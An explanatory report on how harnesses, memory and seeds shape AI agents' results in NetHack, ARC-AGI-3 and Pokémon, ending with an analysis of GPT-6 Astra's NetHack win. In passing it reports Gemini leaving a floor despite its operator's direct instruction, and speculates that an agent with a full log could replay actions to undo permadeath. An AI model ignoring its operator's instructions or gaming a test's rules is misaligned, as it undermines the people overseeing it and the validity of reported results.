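In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues isolated the effect of skills with CodeHack, a library of 78 skills written in Python. A model could use the skills, NetHack's basic commands or both. The agent's memory was the same in all three setups, with the same code tracking the map and inventory and the model seeing five turns of history with the two latest screens.

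As in NetPlay, code carries out each skill and stops early if danger appears. On average across 14 models, skills reduced the number of model calls per game to about a fifth and the cost from $4.35 to $0.59, even though the heroes got deeper. Fewer calls also ease the memory problem, because five turns of history cover much more of the game when the hero can cross a level in one turn.

The skill library could not cover every situation. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault with a guard who demanded that the hero drop the gold, and no skill could do that. With basic commands also available, the model dropped the gold, walked out and went back to using the "explore" skill. On average, models with both skills and basic commands achieved 95% of the progression they achieved with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost.

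Cupiał and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with each set of actions. The reward was the increase in the game's own score. These are the averages for the two models before and after training:

| | Basic commands | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.1 → 1.5 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 1.6 → 4.9 |
| Progression score | 0.2% → 1.7% | 1.5% → 3.9% | 0.9% → 3.5% |
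| Game score | 29 → 269 | 197 → 612 | 85 → 545 |

Cupiał and colleagues emphasise that the gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times larger with skills than with basic commands, but the gain was only about 1.5 times larger in progression and 1.7 times larger in game score. The models with basic commands also learned, but probably by fighting near the top of the dungeon, which raises the hero's experience level without taking the hero deeper. The skill agents also saw more of the game in each round of training, because a round contained a fixed number of model decisions and one skill can last many turns.

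Cupiał and colleagues got better results by first training the small models to imitate a larger one. They collected 1,024 games played by Gemma-4-31B, taught the small models to copy its choices of skill, and then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen's average progression rose from 4.36% with reinforcement learning alone to 5.25%, and Llama's rose from 3.45% to 4.46%. Each game had a fresh seed, so neither model could have improved by memorising a dungeon. Even the better model reached only level 5.9 on average.

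### A complete log and five lives

PRO-LONG, Fox and colleagues' harness, adds a log to an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can run programs and read and write files. The harness has no NetHack skills. After each action, it appends the action, the resulting screen and the agent's short summary of its plan to a text file. The agent can search the file for a word or write a Python program to analyse it, for instance to list every staircase it has seen.

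In NetHack, the agent submits up to 30 actions at once. The harness stops the batch early if the hero takes damage or changes level, if a new monster appears, or if a single action takes several turns. In one game, the harness stopped a batch when the hero had 11 of 40 hit points and a troll was next to him. The agent then zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into a different one.

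The comparison agent had the same model and tools and could write notes, but it had no log. Both agents' prompts also included a page of advice, such as eating before the hero grew weak and never taking the upward stairs on the first level. That advice would have prevented many of the early exits in BALROG's 2024 tests, so part of the improvement since then may come from the prompt.

In the main test, each agent played a "lifetime" of five games in a row on the same seed. A lifetime could exceed 24,000 actions. After a death, a message told the agent that a new attempt had started from that seed and that it should use what it had learned. PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next.

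| Model | Lifetimes per agent | Average best score with the log | Average best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when there were no earlier games to search, but the difference grew over the lifetime. Several PRO-LONG lifetimes began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while most lifetimes without the log kept scoring low. The best single-game scores were 40.8% with GPT-5.6 and 37.9% with Kimi K3.

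Both agents had five chances to get lucky, so luck alone does not explain the gap. But a best-of-five score can magnify a small advantage present from the first game. Comparing average scores in the first and fifth games would measure learning more directly. With only 10 or 15 lifetimes per agent, a few exceptional games also strongly affect the averages.

### How much of the dungeon a seed repeats

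An agent that plays the same dungeon five times could improve by learning where things are. How much this helps depends on how NetHack uses its seed.

The seed determines a long sequence of random numbers. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009), written for a NetHack bot project, explains that two games with the same seed stay identical only while the player's input is identical. Casting a spell uses a different quantity of random numbers from swinging a weapon, so if the player does one in the first game and the other in the second, the games end up at different points in the sequence and later events no longer match.

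Normally, the same sequence also determines the layout of new levels, which NetHack builds when the hero first enters them. An extra swing at a rat on level 1 can therefore change the whole of level 2. Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, another roguelike, used to work this way too. A developer explains in *What is seeding?* that any different action could lead to completely different levels, so the developers separated level building from play. Brogue avoids the problem by giving each level its own seed, as a player points out in the TASVideos forum thread *Brogue*.

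An ordinary NetHack seed repeats only what the game decides before the first move. This includes the hero, the starting equipment, the first level and some facts about the rest of the game, such as which colour of potion heals and which level has the entrance to the Gnomish Mines. The layouts of deeper levels change if the agent plays differently.

In April 2025, StephenOman (2025) added an option to the NetHack Learning Environment that uses a second seed only for building levels, so the dungeon layout stays the same while fights turn out differently. But all levels draw from one sequence of random numbers, so an agent that visits the Mines before level 3 of the main dungeon would probably find different layouts from one that visits them in the opposite order.

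Fox and colleagues say they fixed the seed but do not say whether they used this option. If they did, a PRO-LONG agent could search its log for the stairs on every level it had already visited, and much of its gain could come from knowing the map. Otherwise, the map would help on the first level but hardly at all below it. A hero with a score of 40.8% has passed dungeon level 15 or experience level 12, and knowing where the first staircase is would not get a weak hero that far.

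Other facts about the seed could help more than the map. If the first level contains a powerful wand, the agent can collect it in every later game. A potion that it identified by drinking also keeps the same colour. The agents that Küttler and colleagues trained on only a few seeds showed that this kind of knowledge can matter.

A complete log could also let an agent undo permadeath almost as well as reloading a save would. If the game restarts in exactly the same state, the agent could replay its recorded actions until just before the fatal fight and then do something else. An agent with only a few notes could not do this. Fox and colleagues describe no case of an agent trying it.

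The rest of the gain may be skill that would help in any dungeon, such as learning from an earlier death not to fight a certain monster at low health. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) recommends that memory for strategic games store such general lessons rather than details that may change between episodes. When the seed is repeated, those details also help, so the test does not show whether an agent can distinguish them from general lessons.

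The simplest way to test whether an agent can learn about NetHack in general from its log would be to give it the log from five games and have it play a sixth on a new seed. If it scored well above an agent with no log, it would have learned something that applies beyond a single seed. The existing results show that a searchable record helps an agent on later attempts at the same seed, which is a narrower ability.

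### Why practice helped in NetHack

Models got almost no better with practice on EBR-bench in July, in contrast to the improvement in NetHack. They also replayed the same part of the story each time, so repetition alone is not enough to produce improvement.

The quality of the record may explain part of the difference. The agents in EBR-bench had only summaries and their own untidy notes. In NetHack, agents that could take notes but had no log improved less than those with a log. But notes can't be the whole explanation, because newer models did learn from practice in EBR-bench by October. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 may be better at learning from experience than the models Epoch AI tested in July.

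The games also give different kinds of feedback. A death in NetHack is easy to find in the log, and its cause is often a few screens earlier. In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue builds up over many rounds, and the agent could not learn from any single entry that another deck could have scored twice as much. It could search a perfect record of its playthroughs and still not think of trying that deck. Running EBR-bench with a complete log would help distinguish between these explanations, especially with the models that failed to learn in July.

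### Tests on games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small puzzle games with undisclosed rules, makes it easier to isolate the effect of memory. Its games involve no chance, and a model cannot have read the rules in a guide. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has to work out the goal and what each action does. The score rewards efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns a quarter of the credit.

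On the 25 public games, PRO-LONG raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. Fox and colleagues then removed parts of the harness to see which ones mattered:

- **Tools for searching the log.** An agent that could only read files scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. The ability to write and edit files added just 2.9 points more.
- **Notes.** Deleting the agent's own files after every call barely affected PRO-LONG, which still scored 40.7%. Without the log, the same deletion lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%.
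- **The context window.** Reducing the amount of text GPT-5.5 could hold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 did not hurt PRO-LONG. The agent without a log got steadily worse.

The log was therefore of little use to an agent that could not analyse it with code. In m0r0, a maze game where the agent moves two blocks at once, PRO-LONG wrote a simulation of the rules and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In games where the current screen showed nearly everything the agent needed, both agents did well and the log added little.

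A harness can also preserve the model's reasoning, which PRO-LONG's log mostly leaves out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a separate, semi-private set of games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long.

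GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different reasoning settings, maximum effort for the first and high effort for the second, so a fair comparison has to look at each setting separately:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
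| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the standard harness, and the gap was larger at every other setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, it still scored higher than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less ($23,457 compared with $26,098). The low scores with the standard harness are therefore weak evidence about whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, because much of the difficulty lay in continuing from its own notes.

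The comparison does not show whether the preserved reasoning or the compaction mattered more, because the Provider Adapter adds both. Testers can also read an agent's notes or search its log to see why it made a mistake, but they cannot read its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

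It is unclear how well preserved reasoning would work in NetHack. PRO-LONG needed only around 150 to 200 actions to finish every level in some of the shorter ARC-AGI-3 games. A NetHack game can last more than a hundred times as long, so a harness would have to compress the reasoning repeatedly, and each compression could drop the mention of the mirror.

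## Pokémon runs and the help the model gets

Several AI agents have finished an early Pokémon game since May 2025. One model worked from screenshots alone, while another chose from lists of options that software generated. People call both "beating the game", so the claim means little without a description of the harness.

A program with no general ability can finish Pokémon Red. According to the discussion under Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), a purpose-built bot called PokeBotBad did it in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, and no human player beat that time for almost a year. Runs with language models test how far the models get when nobody has built a solution to the game for them.

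### Why testers chose a game that models already know

Anthropic started the trend in early 2025 by promoting Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model's progress in Pokémon Red. The model won three badges, whereas its predecessor had failed to leave the starting location (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026, *The PokeAgent Challenge*).

Pokémon was a poor test of discovery because every language model has clearly been trained on the walkthroughs, according to the post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026). The first Gemini run got past one city mainly because the model could recall from its training that the way out was behind a tree the hero could cut down. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suggests that the game stayed popular because people know the name, many played it as children, and the leading AI companies were racing each other. Pokémon could also draw a thousand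 viewers late on a Friday night, which none of the better tests did.

Karten and colleagues defend the choice differently, arguing that documentation inflates the results less than it would in a question-and-answer test because there is a gap between knowing about a game and playing it well. The Claude runs partly support this argument, since the models still spent weeks inside one building despite their knowledge of the plot.

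Badges make progress easy to follow, though some are harder to get than others. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) singles out the third because the player has to use Cut, a move that removes certain trees, and then solve a puzzle with hidden buttons. After the eighth badge, the player crosses a cave called Victory Road and fights a final series of trainers.

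### Jev and its list of options

Of the agents that finished a game, Jev had the most help. Jev is a small decision model, not a language model. It receives a list of options and assigns odds to each. It answers quickly but did poorly on Tang and colleagues' tasks. In September 2026, Jev finished Pokémon Red in 37 hours 40 minutes at a total cost of $1.65, making 16,150 decisions, or about one every eight seconds.

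Software read the game's memory, so Jev did not have to interpret the screen. The software also found paths, listed the options and supplied a guide to the next objective. If "go to the gym" is on the list, Jev only has to pick it.

Christian Mathiesen, who built the project, acknowledges in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". He has a reason to emphasise the guide, since the line leads into an advertisement for his company, Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. Even so, the line accurately describes how the system divided the work.

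*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev also had help from a much larger model, Claude Opus 5, which coached it through its dead ends. Dead ends are a particular problem for a model that picks its actions from a list, because if the right action isn't on the list, something outside the model has to supply a new option or a new objective.

When Jev had to choose single buttons instead, it could not leave the first town. The same model finished the game when it had more help, so the help made the difference. Downing's headline unfairly contrasts Jev's success with chatbots that "stalled for months", since those chatbots had to find their own way.

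It is harder to tell how much Jev's choices contributed. One test would be to have a program choose at random from the same lists. Players can finish Pokémon despite making many bad decisions. In 2014, thousands of people typing conflicting commands into a livestream finished Red in a little over 16 days. If random choices also finished the game with Jev's software, Jev's choices would have contributed only the time they saved. A comparison of costs would also have to include Opus 5's coaching and the work of building the software, since $1.65 would cover little of either.

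### Gemini's maps and advisers

In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a 2025 livestream, the model had less help than Jev had but more than Claude had at the time. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. The model received screenshots with text labels and facts from the game's memory, and could read a text map of the area.

Other copies of Gemini helped the main model, including one that occasionally criticised its play and wrote a walkthrough of what to do next. According to the stream's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the walkthrough came from Gemini's training data and could be wrong. Joel Z had considered giving the model an outside guide but decided that this would be unfair. The training data already contains many such guides, though, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

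Another copy of Gemini planned routes. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, because software computed the routes, while Gemini's helper had to simulate a search algorithm by reasoning. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that Claude's tool could only reach squares on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around large obstacles. Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map it had already explored, which could save a day of play on a return trip through a maze.

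Joel Z also changed the harness during the first run. In April 2025 he added the route-planning helper, which got Gemini through a maze in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's underground base. He told Gemini that it had to speak to a certain gang member twice to get a key, because of a bug in the original game. He also once directly instructed it to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but it left the floor anyway.

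Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after about 106,500 steps and 813 hours. Each step is one round of looking, reasoning and acting, and can include several button presses. Karten and colleagues report 406 hours for a later completed run with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Before that first win, Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude, in about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Google employees promoted this as a success for Gemini, but Joel Z attributed it to a better harness and asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Tests with a shared harness support him. Bradshaw reports that a friend who ran models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI found only subtle differences between them, and that without a refined harness they all struggled to leave the hero's bedroom. The friend's own account, *Research Notes* (2025), also concludes that results in Pokémon Red depend heavily on the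 harness.

By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue with less help. It played without the text map, the prepared helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, or advance information about which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own Python programs to find paths.

### Claude's year in Pokémon Red

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude Plays Pokémon and deliberately kept its harness simple. Claude saw the screen with walkable squares marked, and also received its location and the condition of its party. It could use a tool to walk the hero to a visible square, and it kept long-term notes in files. In the early runs, a second Claude also criticised its play. Hershey later removed this critic, along with some visual hints and general advice.

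Claude Opus 4.5 still struggled with the game. It took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., a large office building, and just over 50,000 more to get through it. To progress, it needed a key card lying on the ground. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to notice them, although the harness put a small label on them. It searched the same floors for weeks, then picked up the card on one trip for no clear reason.

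The next area, the Safari Zone, took only 8,000 steps because Opus 4.5 searched it methodically and kept good notes. The model then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It could not work out which switch affected which barrier, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. These four stretches add up to about 200,000 steps.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only 30,000 steps and then got stuck there for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches there. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the delay to poor vision, because the model seemed unable to see the switches and solved the first puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every possible square.

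A viewer who commented on the post gave a different explanation. Opus 4.6 often recognised the tile as unusual but dismissed it as decoration or an item. It once recorded what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have been enough. The model also had to treat odd-looking tiles as worth trying and retain what it learned.

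Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished the game in May 2026. Its harness had new tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots, but it recognised the switches without zooming. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a move called Dig. Earlier Claudes had used Dig to escape from caves when they got stuck, which reset the puzzles.

The new harness also let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses in one step, so it would have needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 even if it had played no better. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons in total. Nobody has run the older models with the new harness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

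### Claude Fable 5 with only screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Anthropic published a time-lapse video of the run, but no code, step count, cost or number of attempts, so readers can't tell how long Fable 5 took, where it got stuck, or whether it failed on other attempts.

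In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), the blogger qingze describes an attempt to reproduce the result with a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, the harness sends the model one screenshot and the model's own notes. The model can press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns it summarises the recent history. The game keeps running while the model thinks. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

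This supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but qingze stopped the run at 2,000 turns, with seven badges and the final trainers still to come. qingze estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. The estimate is based on a 25-hour human playthrough and 19 minutes of game time for the 2,000 turns, but those figures give about 158,000 turns and $5,800. The 19 minutes are also hard to reconcile with a game that ran for nearly seven hours without pausing.

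Fable 5 had no outside guide, and its prompt told it not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games, but its output still showed such knowledge. It wrote that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel", and it received the item 141 turns later. It later recognised a minor trainer by his opening line about shorts and tried to recall his team. As qingze points out, such an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned.

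qingze also ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. In 763 turns, including restarts that sent it back to the beginning three times, Fable 5 never got across one early route. In FireRed, it had visited two towns and delivered the parcel by turn 278. qingze concludes that Fable 5 plays well where it remembers the game in detail.

That explanation is plausible, but single runs of each game are not enough to confirm it. Crystal also has coarser graphics, and the route may be harder to cross. For the follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze kept the same harness and used a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, which was probably too new for the model to have memorised.

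### Dividing the credit

The table shows who did what in four of the completed runs.

| Run | What the models did | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Red, 2026 | Jev picked from a list, and Claude Opus 5 helped at dead ends | Read the game's memory, found paths, listed options and supplied a guide | Built the system of options and guidance |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, 2025 | Chose destinations and moves, while other copies planned routes and gave advice | Labelled the screen and provided a text map | Changed the harness during the run and gave a few hints |
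| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, 2026 | Chose destinations, solved puzzles and kept notes | Marked walkable squares and walked the hero to places on the screen | Added some tools and removed other aids |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, 2026 | Read the screen, found the way and chose the buttons | Delivered screenshots and pressed the buttons | Built a minimal harness |

The table does not list Pokémon guides as help, although all the language models had learned from them. Even a model with a minimal harness can therefore have extensive prior knowledge of the game.

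Labels such as "vision-only" can also mislead. qingze examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gave the model nothing except screenshots. Some were described as showing the model only the screen but added coordinates from the game's memory to every prompt. In one, the screenshot never reached the model.

The credit can't be divided into exact percentages because the parts depend on one another. To make progress, a model has to choose a sensible destination and be able to reach it, so a pathfinder helps only if the model chooses well. The best evidence of what each part contributes comes from changing only that part and running the game again, and the clearest example is Jev's failure with single buttons.

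### Giving every agent the same test

Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, to make Pokémon results comparable. In the role-playing part, agents played Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series released for the Game Boy Advance. They played as fast as they could from the start to the first gym leader, a route with 15 milestones. The game ran in real time, so agents lost time when they reasoned slowly.

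Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route. These are four of them, with human times for comparison:

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 minutes |
| Heatz | Neural networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys | Language model with a pathfinder that read the map from memory | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
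| Deepest | Language model with a guidebook and a pathfinder limited to squares it had seen | 2 h 4 min 29 s |

The two fastest agents did not use a language model to make their moves. Heatz used one beforehand to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to copy the scripts and improve on them. A language model therefore contributed to the winning agent, but the result does not show that the language model could play the route itself.

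The contest set the same route and timing for every team but let teams design their own harnesses. One team, Anthonys, wrote separate instructions for seven phases of the game. Another, Deepest, gave its model reference pictures of important buildings and advice such as which starting Pokémon to choose. Differences between these entries reflect the teams' engineering as well as their models.

Counting actions instead of time would change the order, since Deepest needed 649 actions and Heatz needed 1,608. But the contest counted each batch of button presses an agent sent as one action, regardless of its size. A pathfinder that sends a long walk as one batch therefore lowers the count, as queued presses did for Opus 4.7.

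Karten and colleagues also ran five models with a single harness of their own, which makes the models easier to compare. The harness included pathfinding, stored knowledge, and separate agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking progress. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The runs were timed in real time, which favoured fast models, so this large gap reflects the models' speed as well as how well they chose their moves.

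Without a harness, the models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. General coding agents such as Claude Code also lost track of where they were in the story, even with access to pathfinding. Karten and colleagues concluded that long games need a specialised harness with reliable memory and detailed plans. This was fair for the models of 2025, but Fable 5 has since finished FireRed with far less support.

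*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares newer models by the number of game frames they need to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human world record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, got only as far as receiving the Pokédex, an electronic guide to Pokémon that the hero gets near the start. The other three earned the same number of badges, but Grok took about three times as long as Opus 5. Each model has only one reported run, so luck could explain some of that difference.

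## The NetHack wins of autumn 2026

The Pokémon agents could recover from weeks of mistakes, but an agent playing NetHack has only one life. On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. Kenny, who set up the run and described it on the blog Vaguely Aligned, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In November, the software-testing company Antithesis announced that its search system could find a way to win on nearly 80% of seeds. Unlike Astra, which had to survive a single continuous game, Antithesis's system could return to an earlier point and try something else.

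### Astra's game on a public server

Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public online server. It won on its third attempt, when its dwarven Valkyrie, CodexDelver, ascended after 37,140 game turns, a normal length for an expert's win. Kenny writes that the first attempt came close to winning.

The server wrote its own record of the finished game, so Kenny's word is not the only evidence of the win. The record's file name is timestamped 9 September, presumably when the game started. If so, the game took about twelve days, or up to 29 seconds per turn.

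A public server also makes some kinds of cheating difficult. The server stores the saved game, so a player cannot copy the file before a dangerous fight and restore it after dying. It sends players only the terminal screen, so an agent cannot read the map or the hero's hidden statistics from the game's memory, whereas several Pokémon harnesses do read game memory.

However, the server cannot detect who chose the moves. Readers have to rely on Kenny, who says the agent worked without human help and has published material from all three runs so that others can examine them.

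### A harness that the model wrote

Kenny had built a NetHack harness in January 2026 and tried several models with it, but they struggled. At the time, Kenny was convinced that a language model would need a carefully handcrafted interface to win. Karten and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Pokémon after their 2025 contest. In September, Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

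The harness dealt with the same four problems that human programmers had worked on:

- **Observations.** The model saw the game's terminal with some added structure, so it did not have to rely on the plain character map alone.
- **Actions.** The model could send several actions together, but the harness did not carry them out blindly. A batch of twenty steps saves nineteen model calls, but it can kill the hero if a monster appears after the third step and the hero keeps walking.
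- **Helpers.** Ordinary code did the tedious parts of the game.
- **Memory.** The agent kept its knowledge in files instead of one enormous conversation.

Earlier systems had already used all of these ideas. NetPlay had skills in 2024, Glyphbox combined skills with notes in January 2026, and PRO-LONG stopped a batch when the hero took damage. Astra may have learned some of these ideas from published code. But in those systems a programmer had to guess what the model would need, while Astra could design its own harness and rewrite any helper that failed.

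When Jev finished Pokémon Red, people had built the lists of options that made its choices easy. Astra wrote its own code for pathfinding and record-keeping, so its result is evidence of its programming as well as its play. It is weaker evidence that the model could choose each move well without that help. Running an older model with Astra's harness would help separate programming skill from playing skill. If the older model also got deep into the dungeon, the harness would deserve much of the credit.

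The agent also played with access to NetHack's source code, which contains exact rules that the screen never shows. For example, a hero close to death can pray for rescue, but prayer fails if the hero has prayed too recently. The game tracks this with a hidden counter, and in version 3.6 a hero in serious trouble can pray successfully only if the counter is at 200 or below. A player who has read the code can estimate when it is safe to pray instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

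Astra had probably already learned much about NetHack in training, but with the source it could check a rule instead of relying on an imperfect memory. Human players read the source too, so this access did not give Astra an unusual advantage over experienced players. The source did not show where the stairs were or what lay behind a door, because the server generated the dungeon. But it removed much of the need to work out unknown rules, so the win is poor evidence of how Astra would handle a game without documentation.

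### Why the same model reached only 20.61% on BALROG

Astra won one of its three games on Hardfought, and a win scores 100% on BALROG's scale. The best of its five games on the BALROG leaderboard scored 20.61%. Singling out the win can't explain the whole difference, because even if the two unsuccessful Hardfought games had scored zero, the three would have averaged 33%, which is still higher than Astra's best game on BALROG.

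The two sets of games differed in many ways:

| | BALROG leaderboard | Hardfought |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Five independent games | Three games, the last of them a win |
| Harness | The same simple agent for every model | Written by Astra |
| What the model saw | The benchmark's standard observations | A terminal with added structure |
| Actions | One permitted action at a time | Batches of actions, with helper code |
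| Memory | Recent observations | Files that the agent could keep and reread |
| Reference material | None during play | NetHack's source code |
| Game version | 3.6.6 | 3.6.7 |

The change of version is the least likely explanation, since the two releases are almost the same game. The interface could matter much more. BALROG runs NetHack through the NetHack Learning Environment, and ICLR Blogposts argues that this environment limits what an agent can see and do so much that much of the game's complexity is out of reach. The changes it proposes improved agents' results. The environment may not allow the right response to a threat, even when a model can identify it.

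Memory is another strong candidate. A searchable log improved the NetHack scores of Fox and colleagues' agents, and Astra did far better on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned these unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. An agent that sees only its latest observations would soon lose such notes in NetHack.

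The table leaves out some differences that are harder to specify. A dwarven Valkyrie is a strong character, so any BALROG game that began with a weaker one was harder. The model's reasoning setting affects how carefully it reasons about each move. Benchmarks usually stop a game after a fixed number of steps, while the game on Hardfought could continue as long as the agent kept playing. The agent may also have carried code or notes from one attempt to the next, whereas BALROG's games were independent.

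No published comparison changes these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The most informative next test would be to keep Astra's harness but remove the source code, then restore the source code and give the agent random roles. The 20.61% was a poor guide to what Astra could do with better tools, but it is still a fair result for the leaderboard's purpose of comparing models under BALROG's conditions.

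### What one win in three attempts shows

One win in three games suggests a win rate of 33%, but three games are very few. The usual exact method for a 95% interval asks which win rates are compatible with the result:

- **Lower limit.** If the true win rate is p, the chance of at least one win in three games is 1 − (1 − p)³. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.8%.
- **Upper limit.** The chance of no more than one win is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)². This falls to 2.5% when p is about 91%.

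The interval therefore runs from about 1% to 91%, so the result could have come from an agent that nearly always wins or one that nearly always dies.

The calculation assumes that Kenny decided in advance to run three games. Someone who wants to see a first win is more likely to keep running games until it happens, so the last game is always a win. Under that rule, the upper limit depends on the probability that the first two games both fail, which is (1 − p)². Setting this to 2.5% lowers the upper limit to 84%, while the lower limit stays the same.

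Stopping at the first win also makes the simple fraction too high on average. Suppose many agents each win 10% of their games and stop after their first win. Some would win on the first attempt and report 100%, others would win on the second and report 50%, and so on. Their reported win rates would average about 26%, more than twice the true rate.

People also hear about successes more often than failures. Suppose ten hobbyists each ran an agent with a 5% win rate for three games. There is a 79% chance that at least one of them would win, and those who didn't might never write about their attempts. Kenny reported the two failures along with the win, which helps readers judge this run, but nobody knows how many similar projects ended without a post.

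The three games may not have had the same chance of success. If Astra improved its code or notes after each failure, it could have been more likely to win by the third attempt, and a single percentage would describe none of the three games well. A new series with the harness frozen would avoid this problem.

A single win shows that the agent can win NetHack, which no earlier result had shown for a language model. An agent does not survive 37,140 turns by luck, because it has too many chances to die.

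If every turn carried the same risk of death, an agent with a one-in-three chance of surviving 37,140 turns would die roughly once every 34,000 turns on average. At the bottom of the interval, where the win rate is 0.8%, it would die about once every 7,800 turns. The real risk is uneven, since some fights are far more dangerous than walking along an empty corridor. But even at the lowest win rate in the interval, the agent would make fatal mistakes very rarely. Its win rate could still be low because NetHack is so long.

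The agent's near-win on its first attempt also makes it less likely that its later win came from one unusually lucky game.

Küttler and colleagues' standard for solving NetHack is ten wins in a row with random characters on unseen seeds. Meeting it would be much stronger evidence of an agent's ability than the autumn wins. Ten wins out of ten would put the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate at 69%. At the pace of Astra's winning game, ten games played one after another would take about four months.

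### The bots that won before

Programs without a language model had won NetHack years earlier. Ryan and colleagues count two bot wins before Ryan began working on the game in 2020, both on an older version than Antithesis used. BotHack, a hand-written program, won in 2015 without human help. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

A program that works out its place in NetHack's sequence of random numbers can predict the result of each possible action and choose the luckiest. TAEB described this approach in 2009. *SWAGGINZZZ* reports that the 2019 bot used a cluster of rented computers for the prediction and ascended in 7 minutes 15 seconds, after only 2,087 turns.

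A person played the first six minutes of that game, looking for a fountain. Drinking from a fountain in NetHack very occasionally summons a demon that grants a wish, so fountains are valuable to a program that can predict when this will happen. The program played for about a minute. According to Ryan and colleagues, it relied on ways of advancing the random number generator without using game turns, and developers quickly removed those methods.

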